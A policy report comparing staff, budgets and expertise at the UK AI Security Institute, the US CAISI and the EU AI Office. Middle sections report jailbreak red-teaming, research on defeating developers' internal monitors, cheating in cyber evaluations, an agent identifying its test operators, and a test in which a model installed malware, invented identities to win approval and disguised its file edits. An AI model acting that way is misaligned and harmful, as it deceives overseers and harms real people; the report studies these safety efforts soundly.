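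Irving left for family reasons and moved back to California, though he continues to advise AISI. In his farewell essay, he invited experienced research directors to take over his job, and AISI does not seem to have announced a replacement. The November careers page also lists Yarin Gal as a former research director. His departure may not be part of the 2026 turnover, since the June list of leaders already included Chris Summerfield as research director and did not include Gal.

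Other researchers left AISI with Irving. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* announces a nonprofit for alignment research whose founders include Irving and two members of AISI's Alignment Team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and says that more researchers from that team are joining. The nonprofit has $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* promises pay well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it won't match the equity that frontier developers offer.

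Others have also gone to nonprofits. Brigit Goebelbecker, the AISI strategist, became chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation in October 2026. Peter Wallich, formerly a senior adviser on AI risk, is now at the Constellation Institute, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. None of these people went to a frontier developer, but they include only leavers whose new jobs were announced.

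AISI does not appear to publish a retention rate. The growth in its technical staff up to June 2026 means it hired more people than it lost, but doesn't show how long they stayed. Some staff told the New York Times that they saw the work as a "tour of duty", so a fair amount of turnover may be expected. Turnover does more harm when it is concentrated in one team, and several of the 2026 departures were from the alignment team.

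### What the staff have produced

A headcount can't show whether these people are able to judge a frontier model. The tests they have built and run are better evidence.

One of AISI's most demanding tests uses "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack instead of answering separate questions about hacking. AISI built two and tested seven models on them, according to its blog. One attack on a corporate network has 32 steps and would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end.

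AISI's staff also examined whether such tests measure what a model can really do, which required people who could run the models themselves. With Irregular, a security company, they found that recent models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when testers let them generate more text. A later study found that raising the limit on computing power also changed how fast frontier models appeared to be improving. An official who knew only that a model had failed a test might conclude that it lacked the ability, when the tester had stopped too soon.

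The red team also does practical work on safeguards. For one demonstration, Davies and three colleagues used an algorithm to bombard a chatbot with thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. They also needed only about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking tips. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that the time AISI needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The increase probably reflects better safeguards, since the attackers had presumably not become less skilled. AISI could still get around the protections of every system it tested.

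In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks without permission. In such attacks, an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI reported that Astra did this in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, a comparison that a developer might not have volunteered.

AISI's record also includes a serious failure. During a cyber test in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes what appears to be the same test, in which the model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to look harmless. Researchers stopped the test after about an hour.

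AISI had some warning that its test environments revealed too much. In April it reported that, despite initial countermeasures, an agent inside one of them had identified AISI and one of its human operators, and had reconstructed some of its research activities. The summer incident suggests that AISI's security engineering had not kept up with the models it was testing. AISI did better in its response. It disclosed the incident, published an investigation into why the model had behaved that way, and on 1 October described its security changes and the work still to do.

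Much of this evidence comes from AISI itself, which has an interest in looking competent. Davies says developers try to fix the problems his team reports, and Anthropic's own assessment of the summer incident supports AISI's account of what the model did. But AISI shares a lot of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so outsiders cannot count how many of its findings led to fixes.

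### How much of the work concerns alignment

A body could be very good at finding ways to misuse a model but unable to judge whether the model is aligned. Irving's essay explains why the two kinds of work differ. AISI can try to break defences where developers agree on a threat and have built safeguards against it, as they have for biological misuse. When AISI began its research on control, no developer had any defences, so its researchers split into teams to invent some and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors, and in July 2026 AISI reported on its attempts to defeat frontier companies' internal monitors. Irving calls alignment "subtler still" than control.

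AISI's publications are split fairly evenly between the misuse of AI and the behaviour of models themselves. By a rough count of its blog posts from January to October 2026, about a dozen cover what people could do with AI in hacking, biology or fraud, and about ten cover models' own conduct or ways to control it. Most of the rest are about tools and partnerships. Posts on misuse were clearly more common in the first half of the year, but the two groups have been about equal since July. The division is imprecise, because a model that can break into a network is dangerous whether a criminal directs it or it acts on its own.

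The alignment work includes tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and studies of when and why models act against users' intentions. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This is relevant to both alignment research and capability testing, because cheating is misbehaviour that also distorts capability scores, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

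AISI pays outsiders to do much of its alignment research. AISI says its Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields from mathematics to economics. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including partners' money. Grants bring in specialists whom AISI might never persuade to become civil servants, but these specialists may not be available when a developer submits a safety argument that somebody has to assess within weeks. The Alignment Team ran the project, so AISI lost some of the people best able to judge the results when staff left for Resolution.

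Irving's experience weakens the common objection that serious safety research can happen only inside a frontier developer. He believed this when he left DeepMind, but now calls it "a bad take". He still thinks that some research goes most smoothly inside a company, such as work that needs full-scale training or complete access to the internals of the newest models. An official would need both to check a developer's account of how it trained a model. AISI says that its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reported that its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. Both may be true if companies describe their methods in general terms and withhold the details.

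The government is now relying more heavily on AISI's judgement about alignment. De Zoete and Burnikell's (2026) *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, published on 30 November, advised him on the growing risks. It warned that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham repeated the letter's conclusions to a parliamentary committee that day. He also gave AISI more to do. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

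## How is the US centre CAISI staffed?

CAISI has a fraction of AISI's funding and staff, and has had three leaders since April 2026. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". It is a research unit within NIST, with offices in Washington and San Francisco. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes it as a start-up inside government, which is also how AISI describes itself.

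### Headcount

NIST gives no headcount on its public pages about the centre. The firmest figure comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which reported in July 2026 that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. That would mean CAISI had fewer than 83 people if the comparison is with AISI's whole staff of about 250, or about 35 at most if it is with only AISI's technical staff of just over 100.

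CAISI's budget provides a rough check on its staff numbers. In February 2026, CAISI advertised a research post at $121,785 to $197,200 a year, according to Fresh Gov Jobs' *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026). If the average employee costs $250,000, including benefits and office space, CAISI's regular $10 million would pay for 40 people, and the roughly $15 million it has this year would pay for 60, with nothing left for computing. CAISI therefore probably has a few dozen people on its payroll. More may work there, since its budget may not cover guest researchers or staff on loan from other agencies.

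### What the teams work on

CAISI has six teams. Cyber tests whether models could help with hacking, and Chem/Bio tests whether they could help with chemical or biological weapons. Frontier Assessment compares American and foreign models and works with developers on tests before release. Agent Security looks for ways to attack AI agents, such as hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to take control of an agent that reads it. Applied Systems studies how people use AI in real work, and Partnerships manages agreements with companies and writes guidelines.

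None of the six teams is an alignment team. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre's closest work to alignment is Agent Security's work on reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, and its published research on how agents cheat in evaluations. If Anthropic sent CAISI its argument that the risk from misalignment is low, some individuals there could probably assess it, but doing so would not be any team's main job.

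CAISI also draws on outside expertise. It chairs a taskforce on national security testing whose members include the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to a March briefing by NIST (2026). It has research agreements with METR, RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon University, among others. Scale AI's DualChem test came from one such partnership. FedScoop reported on it in late October, so some of the centre's joint work was still becoming public then. This network helps most with weapons and hacking, where other agencies have specialists. It helps less with understanding how a developer trained its model, because none of those agencies trains frontier models.

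### Six times or eight times?

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that normally pays for agencies' computer systems. The loan is spread over two years, so it adds about $5 million to this year's budget.

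Reports disagree about how much richer AISI is, mainly because some count the loan and others don't.

| Report | US funding | Loan included? | UK budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, July 2026 | about $15 million | Yes | almost 6 |
| Associated Press, November 2026 | $10 million | No | about 8 |

AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used in May. That is 5.9 times $15 million, which matches Transformer's figure, and 8.8 times $10 million. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the second multiple, probably rounded down or based on a slightly lower British figure. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the $10 million figure, which excludes the loan, is a better guide to how many permanent staff each body can afford, because a manager would be unwise to create permanent jobs with borrowed money that runs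 out in two years.

AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so it has up to about twice as much to spend per employee. Some of that money pays for research outside AISI, such as the Alignment Project's grants.

### The bills in Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored a bill, H.R. 9363, that would make CAISI permanent in law and provide it with $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte told a hearing the next month that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million a year.

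His own bill falls so far short of that because, Transformer reports, a bill cannot authorise more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Committee on Appropriations, which for CAISI is $20 million. Transformer says this rule stopped lawmakers' amendments to raise the amount before anyone could formally introduce them. But FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered and then withdrew an amendment for $100 million, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said she would have supported it.

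Even the $20 million is not certain, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriation. If it did, CAISI's regular budget would double but still be less than a quarter of AISI's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, an American research group, told Transformer that CAISI could then do roughly the same work as now, but slightly more of it and slightly better. With $100 million, CAISI would have a somewhat larger budget than AISI.

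Hardly anyone in this debate argues for a smaller centre. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". OpenAI has asked for more money and support for the centre, according to the Associated Press. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, also called for more capacity. Yet the appropriation stayed at $10 million for three years, so inflation reduced its real value while the models became harder to test.

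The bill would also order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and become a separate agency within the Commerce Department or join another part of the department. A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would move CAISI out of NIST and authorise $100 million. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State instead, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with a safety tester's priorities.

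### Who runs it

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. The most damaging change came in April 2026, when the White House removed Collin Burns, a well-regarded former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

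Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over the same month and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. If so, CAISI had not had a director who was expected to stay since Burns. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He has also been director of NIST since 30 June.

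In July the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The centre still didn't have one on 8 November, according to the Associated Press, and NIST listed no director on the centre's page on 24 November. The department seems not to have named one by the end of that month.

The autumn renaming replaced "AI" in the centre's title with the president's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". The new name was on the centre's careers page by 30 September. The change does not seem to have brought new work, since NIST says on that page that the centre's 17 tasks from the July 2025 AI Action Plan "remain relevant".

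Officially, CAISI reports to the director of NIST. But on 12 October CNA carried a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

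Nobody has named the three officials, and it is unclear whether they have moved. The informal reporting that the Associated Press described in November is a looser arrangement than a move. Losing three senior people from a centre of a few dozen would be serious if they were scientists who ran tests, and less so if they were managers.

Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, but it is not yet clear who is in charge. In October Trump also named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force and is responsible for coordinating federal work on AI. CAISI's staff may not know whether their instructions will come from NIST,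 the Commerce Secretary, Kratsios and Cairncross, or Clayton.

### How good are its people?

CAISI has a small budget, but Transformer wrote in July that it is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

Some of CAISI's engineering supports that view. To study hijacking, its staff built a working imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files, so that they could watch how an agent handled a malicious instruction in ordinary surroundings. They also built an automated evolutionary search system that tries many attacks, keeps the most successful, alters them and tries again. They measure a model's security by how much searching it takes to break it. According to NIST, this work showed that standard security tests often make models look safer than they are against an attacker who adapts. Reviewers need to be able to find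 this kind of flaw in a developer's own results.

Transformer points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. The system cards are weak evidence of what CAISI found, because its agreements with developers provide for sharing results confidentially. It may also have found less, as one would expect of a smaller team.

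CAISI owes much of its standing in alignment to Paul Christiano. He joined the US institute in 2024 as head of AI safety, to design and run tests of frontier models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024). He previously led the language model alignment team at OpenAI and did pioneering work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He therefore has experience training models, which is the kind of experience a reviewing body finds hardest to hire. He also founded the Alignment Research Center and started the evaluation project that became METR.

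Christiano still appears to have a post at CAISI, but he no longer does that job. On 9 September, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit, and wrote that he "served" at CAISI. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement described him as a current senior technical adviser at CAISI, and said that he would be a voting member of only the nonprofit's board and an observer on the company's. The Foundation's account is probably right, because it adds that he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, which he would not need to do if he had left CAISI.

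He no longer adds to CAISI's capacity to test models, though, so counting him among its experts overstates what it can do. CAISI does not seem to have announced a new head of AI safety.

### The 2025 cuts at NIST

In February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, according to *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025). Probationary employees are mostly in their first year or two in a post, and the government can dismiss them more easily than other staff. The AI Safety Institute was especially exposed because it was little more than a year old. For example, NIST created Christiano's staff page in April 2024, so he had probably been there for less than a year. Axios reported at the time that the dismissals could "gut" the institute.

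That was a prediction, and there seems to be no public count of how many institute staff actually lost their jobs. The figure of 497 covered all of NIST, including people who worked on subsidies for chip factories, so it can't be used to estimate the institute's losses. Frazier at one point treats it as a loss of about 500 AI experts, which must be far too high. By October 2024, a recruitment drive across the federal government had hired only 250 AI specialists.

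The institute survived and was recruiting again within a year. NIST advertised for an AI research scientist in December 2025, and the Agent Security post followed in February 2026. These vacancies show that CAISI had money to hire, but not whether it was replacing staff it had lost.

### Does the instability keep people away?

Kratsios told the July hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted it to attract talented people for "tours of duty". Someone who gives up that pay for a couple of years presumably wants to do useful work that the government will act on. The events of 2026 make this harder to promise. A candidate can't know who will lead CAISI or whether it will stay in NIST. Its reports might never be published, and the White House largely ignored its tests when deciding on export controls for Anthropic's models that summer.

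Burns's removal could do more specific harm. If people at frontier developers conclude that they could lose a government job because of where they have worked, CAISI would lose a sizeable part of the small group with experience of training frontier models. The removal may not have had that effect, because Burns was the director, a more political post than research engineer, and Christiano's years at OpenAI did not stop him from working under two administrations.

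This reasoning is plausible but remains an inference, because CAISI has not published how many people apply, how many decline job offers, or why people leave. The Associated Press mentions departures but gives no number or reasons.

Recruitment was already difficult before Burns was removed in April 2026, so the removal can't have caused these problems, though it may have made them worse. In February, CAISI advertised a vacancy under a special hiring power for occupations in which NIST has "a severe shortage of candidates", according to USAJOBS. That phrase is a legal formula and covers NIST as a whole, so it doesn't measure CAISI's own shortage. But in March NIST also asked its outside advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster. The 2025 cuts might have contributed. Frazier predicted that AI experts would have second thoughts about government work once they saw how insecure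 it was.

By 30 September 2026 all six of CAISI's teams said they were not hiring, which made candidates' doubts less important for the time being. NIST gave no reason, but the flat budget, the lack of a permanent director or uncertainty about the move to the White House could explain it. There may still be other ways to join. Applied Systems takes part in a fellowship scheme with application rounds in February and August, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher posts. While the teams have no vacancies, instability harms staffing mainly by making existing staff more likely to leave.

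Transformer argues that H.R. 9363 would help CAISI recruit, because a centre established in law would be harder for a hostile administration to abolish. That would reassure candidates who fear that CAISI might close, but it would be less reassuring to those thinking of Burns, because making the centre permanent would not by itself protect its director.

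## How is the EU AI Office staffed?

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, but only about half work on enforcing the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, it has six units, four of which promote AI or coordinate AI policy in fields such as robotics and health. The two that enforce the Act are Regulation and Compliance (A2) and AI Safety (A3), which oversees the most capable general-purpose models.

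### Headcount since 2024

In February 2024 the Commission expected the AI Office to need about 100 people, 20 transferred from its own departments and 80 from elsewhere (Euronews, 2024). It also told member states that the EU's 2021–2027 budget had not allowed for extra funding. By May the plan had grown to 140 people, about 80 of whom the Commission still had to recruit (Kroet, 2024).

Recruitment took longer than planned. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, complained that the office had only about 85 staff, about 30 of whom worked specifically on implementing the Act (Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*). In May 2025 it had 100 staff and aimed for 140 by the end of the year, according to Kroet in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. In autumn 2025, Transformer reported that the office had more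 than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 before the end of the year.

In June 2026 Virkkunen told a Polish MEP that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. When the office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, the compliance and safety units had 71 people together, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, puts the safety unit at 37, which would leave 34 in compliance.

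| Date | Figure | Whom it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 85 | Whole office | Voss |
| December 2024 | about 30 | Staff working specifically on the AI Act | Voss |
| May 2025 | 100 | Whole office | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | over 125 | Whole office | Transformer |
| June 2026 | over 140 | Whole office | Pisonero Hernández |
| June 2026 | over 40 | AI Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
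| August 2026 | 37 | AI Safety unit | tportal |
| August 2026 | 71 | Compliance and safety units | Politis |

If Voss's 30 people were roughly the staff of the two enforcement units, those units more than doubled in 20 months and accounted for most of the office's growth. The Commission's web page still listed a total of "more than 125" after 7 May 2026, but that figure was probably out of date.

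The two figures for the safety unit differ slightly. Several people may have left between June and August, or Virkkunen may have counted people Politico left out, such as trainees or hires who had not yet started.

### How many are technical?

Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit has 37 staff, so probably between 19 and 37 of them are technical. Transformer reported that the office recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds in 2024, which fits that range, although some of them may have joined other units or left since. Even 37 would be little more than a third of AISI's technical staff. CAISI is closer in size, with a few dozen people in all.

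The emphasis on cybersecurity matters because cyberattacks are only one of four systemic risks that the Commission has said developers must assess. The others are help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. Alignment work is most relevant to loss of control. A security specialist could check whether a developer's test environment would contain a model that tried to escape, but might not know whether an alignment test had revealed the model's real behaviour.

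The Commission does not disclose the names of junior officials, so outsiders can identify only a few of the staff. Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and RAND, was the safety unit's first employee. Friederike Grosse-Holz came from AISI, and Simon Möller, who leads work on AI safety, came from Google in Zurich. It isn't clear whether Möller helped train frontier models there. Wout Schellaert evaluated models for OpenAI as a contractor in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and had left by the summer of 2026, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). At least two others moved to AISI in 2025, Transformer reported. In a unit of 37, a handful of departures could remove all the expertise on a particular risk.

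### The posts planned for 2027

In the summer of 2026 the European Commission began looking for more enforcement staff. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates that there will be about 40 contract posts during 2027, mainly in the compliance and safety units. If the office fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will grow from 71 people to about 111.

The recruitment is uncertain because the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028–2034. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop it. The Commission also hires from a database of interested candidates as vacancies arise, so the new staff would arrive gradually.

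Only some of them would be technical. The call has four job profiles:

- Technology specialists would build and run model evaluations, investigate possible infringements and monitor developments in AI.
- Legal officers would investigate infringements and help to write guidelines and secondary legislation.
- Operations specialists would keep track of the office's dealings with developers, prepare briefings and chase missed deadlines.
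- Paralegals would research the law and manage evidence and case files.

The Commission does not say how many people it wants for each profile. An even split would bring ten technology specialists, but some of them might never test a model. The technology specialist profile includes project managers, compliance auditors and people who forecast AI trends, as well as experts in machine learning, security and AI safety.

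Press reports make it easy to count these people twice. In *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, an Associated Press story of 31 July, McNeil (2026) wrote that the EU was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people who will begin monitoring AI companies". The word "additional" suggests the 2027 posts, but candidates for those had until 8 September to express an interest, so none could have begun work that weekend. The existing safety unit had almost exactly 38 people and did gain new powers then, so McNeil may have mistaken it for a new team. In either case, adding the 38 to the 71 would be wrong, because they were either already in that total or not yet hired.

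Earlier, in November 2025, the office wanted another 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out AI systems under supervision, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The 40 posts may be a reduced version of that plan or a separate request.

### Two empty posts at the top

For its first year and a half, the office had no dedicated head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the office, also ran the safety unit until the end of 2025. That December, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that Matthieu Delescluse would fill the unit's top post, vacant since June 2024. Delescluse took over in January 2026.

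Delescluse is a long-serving Commission official who previously worked on telecommunications policy, including roaming charges, and on allocating technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no specific experience in AI safety. Like AISI under de Zoete, the unit therefore has to rely on people other than its head for much of its technical judgement.

According to the job advertisement, the AI Office's scientific adviser leads its scientific approach to general-purpose AI and focuses on testing and evaluating models with the safety unit. The Commission advertised the job in November and December 2024 and received dozens of applications, but it still had no adviser a year later. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford. Politis calls him chief scientific adviser, which appears to be the same post. The post was vacant for at least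 18 months after the office's launch, and perhaps for more than two years.

Petropoulos and Reddel warned about this a few months after the launch, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They argued that the adviser would strongly influence hiring, and that the office would struggle to attract scientists without a well-qualified leader. They contrasted the office with the British and American institutes, which had quickly recruited researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI.

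The office attracted good people before it filled either post, including Brauner, Möller and Grosse-Holz, so the warning was at least partly wrong. Its slow growth fits the argument, but low pay and slow hiring procedures would also explain it. The vacancies may have harmed the office's work more than its recruitment. In the summer of 2025, the safety unit had no permanent head and the office had no scientific adviser when the unit produced its code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the Act.

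### What the staff have to do

The workload is heaviest for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, whose failures could do large-scale harm. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and summarise its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The office's staff must check all this, and the job descriptions in the 2026 call suggest they divide the work roughly as follows.

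| Task | What it involves | Who would mainly do it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Discussing with a developer how it assesses and reduces risks | Technology specialists; operations staff for follow-up |
| Information request | Deciding what to demand and drafting a binding request | Legal officers and technology specialists |
| Document review | Checking risk assessments, test results, copyright policies and incident reports | Technology specialists for the tests, legal officers for copyright |
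| Model evaluation | Building tests and running them, if necessary with access to source code | Technology specialists |
| Investigation | Gathering evidence and interviewing company staff | A team drawn from all the profiles |
| Corrective measures and fines | Negotiating or ordering changes and defending the decision | Legal officers; technology specialists to judge whether a fix works |

Lawyers can take the lead on a fine, but almost every earlier step needs someone who understands the model.

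The technical staff are spread thinly, by a rough estimate. If all of them are in the safety unit, the office would have between 19 and 37 people to supervise frontier developers. The number of developers is less certain. Press reports and official statements mention OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Amazon, DeepSeek and Moonshot, so ten is a reasonable assumption for those with models at or near the frontier. A wider count would use the 27 companies that had signed the code of practice by September 2025, although not all of them make models with systemic risk and some important developers, such as Meta, have not signed.

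| Developers to supervise | With 19 technical staff | With 37 technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (assumed) | 1.9 each | 3.7 each |
| 27 (signatories in September 2025) | 0.7 each | 1.4 each |

The best guess is therefore two to four technical staff per frontier developer. Ten more technology specialists in 2027 would raise that to between three and five. Two to four people would struggle to keep up with a single company, since Anthropic published four system cards between July and November 2026, and each needs the same kind of checking as Opus 5.5.

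The office probably can't give each developer its own complete team, because no group of two to four could include an expert on each of the four systemic risks. If the specialists worked across companies instead, each risk would have between five and nine of them, which is enough for real expertise in the subject but not enough to evaluate several new models at once.

These ratios also make the office look better staffed than it is, because the same staff have other duties. The office runs separate complaint channels for citizens, for whistleblowers at AI developers and for companies that build on others' models. The AI omnibus, a package of amendments, also makes it responsible for AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Council of the EU adds an EU-level sandbox, which the office is to set up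 from 2028. Before the omnibus, Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities in all.

### How many would be enough?

In December 2024, Voss called for more than 200 people in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. He argued this partly on the grounds that AISI, which had no law to enforce, seemed to have more than 150 staff, five times as many as the 30 people he counted working on the AI Act. Virkkunen had also promised 200 staff by the end of 2025 for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, and Voss wanted the Commission to show the same ambition for AI.

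The British comparison is a weak guide to how many staff a regulator needs, because much of AISI's work is research, and the AI Office can read the published results without repeating it. The Digital Services Act is a better comparison because the same Commission enforces both laws against large technology companies. Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer for question E-001868/25*, gave a target of 202 full-time equivalents by the end of 2025, which appears to be for the Digital Services Act team. If the Commission met that target, the team is nearly three times the size of the AI Act units. Even with all 40 new posts filled, the AI Act units would be only a little over half the size of that team.

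The size of the Digital Services Act team does not prove that AI regulation needs 200 people too. Christoph points out that the team could draw on years of experience in enforcing EU competition law. The AI Office has no comparable experience of judging frontier models, so it might get less done even with as many staff. But few companies can train such models, which limits the number of cases.

Voss argues more persuasively that the office needs experts in every systemic risk, in market developments and in the law, and has to keep pace with the technology. Having fewer developers to oversee doesn't greatly reduce the number of specialists needed, since one frontier model can pose all four risks. This supports a larger office but doesn't show how large it should be.

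Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Voss's 200 also covers the compliance unit's other work, so the two demands are closer than they look. Christoph, who cites the 160 figure, says Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, but he does not explain how it calculated the number.

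The number of staff needed depends on how closely the Office supervises developers. If it had a permanent team of three technologists, two lawyers and one operations specialist for each of ten frontier developers, it would need 60 people. Adding five shared specialists for each of the four systemic risks would bring the total to 80, more than the 71 who now handle the whole Act. Doubling the size of the teams assigned to developers would raise the total to 140. Based on these assumed team sizes, 160 seems plausible for close supervision but more than a lighter approach would need.

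If the enforcement staff did grow from 30 to 71 in 20 months, the two units gained about two people a month. At that rate, they would have 160 people in early 2030 and 200 in late 2031, about six years after Voss's deadline. Pour Demain's target of 160 would take longer to reach if it excludes staff who work on other parts of the Act.

The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that the office has established the "structures and competencies" it needs to use its powers. The office has held technical dialogues with developers since 2025. When the Polish MEP asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules, Virkkunen also mentioned support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The office can call on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts.

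The Commission can also save effort by scrutinizing some developers less than others. According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines promise more trust to companies that sign the code of practice, while other companies can expect more requests for information and have to provide more detail. This lets a small staff concentrate on fewer companies, but it works only if signing the code is good evidence that a developer does careful safety work.

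The Commission considers the office ready to begin, but its plan to recruit 40 more people suggests that it thinks 71 is too few for the years ahead. Jimmy Farrell, who works on EU AI policy at Pour Demain, said that adequate resources are "not everything". He thinks the office also needs competitive salaries, secure contracts and direct lines of communication to attract the people it wants.

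## How much less do governments pay?

The most senior technical staff at AISI and CAISI earn a little under $200,000 a year. Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that technical workers at the leading AI companies can easily get pay packages worth more than $1 million, and that a few get hundreds of millions. Much of the difference is equity (shares or rights to buy them), so the gap in salary alone is much smaller.

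| Employer | Junior | Experienced | Most senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2026 | £65,000–£95,000 ($87,000–$127,000) | £105,000–£135,000 ($140,000–$180,000) | £145,000 ($193,000) |
| CAISI in Washington, 2026 | $85,447–$133,142 | $121,785–$187,093 | $169,279–$197,200 |
| CAISI in San Francisco, 2026 | $93,358–$145,468 | $133,060–$197,200 | $184,950–$197,200 |
| AI Office, 2025 | from about $55,000 | | up to about $120,000 |
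| Frontier developers, salary only, 2025 | | often $300,000 or more | |
| Frontier developers, with equity, 2025 | | | $1 million or more |

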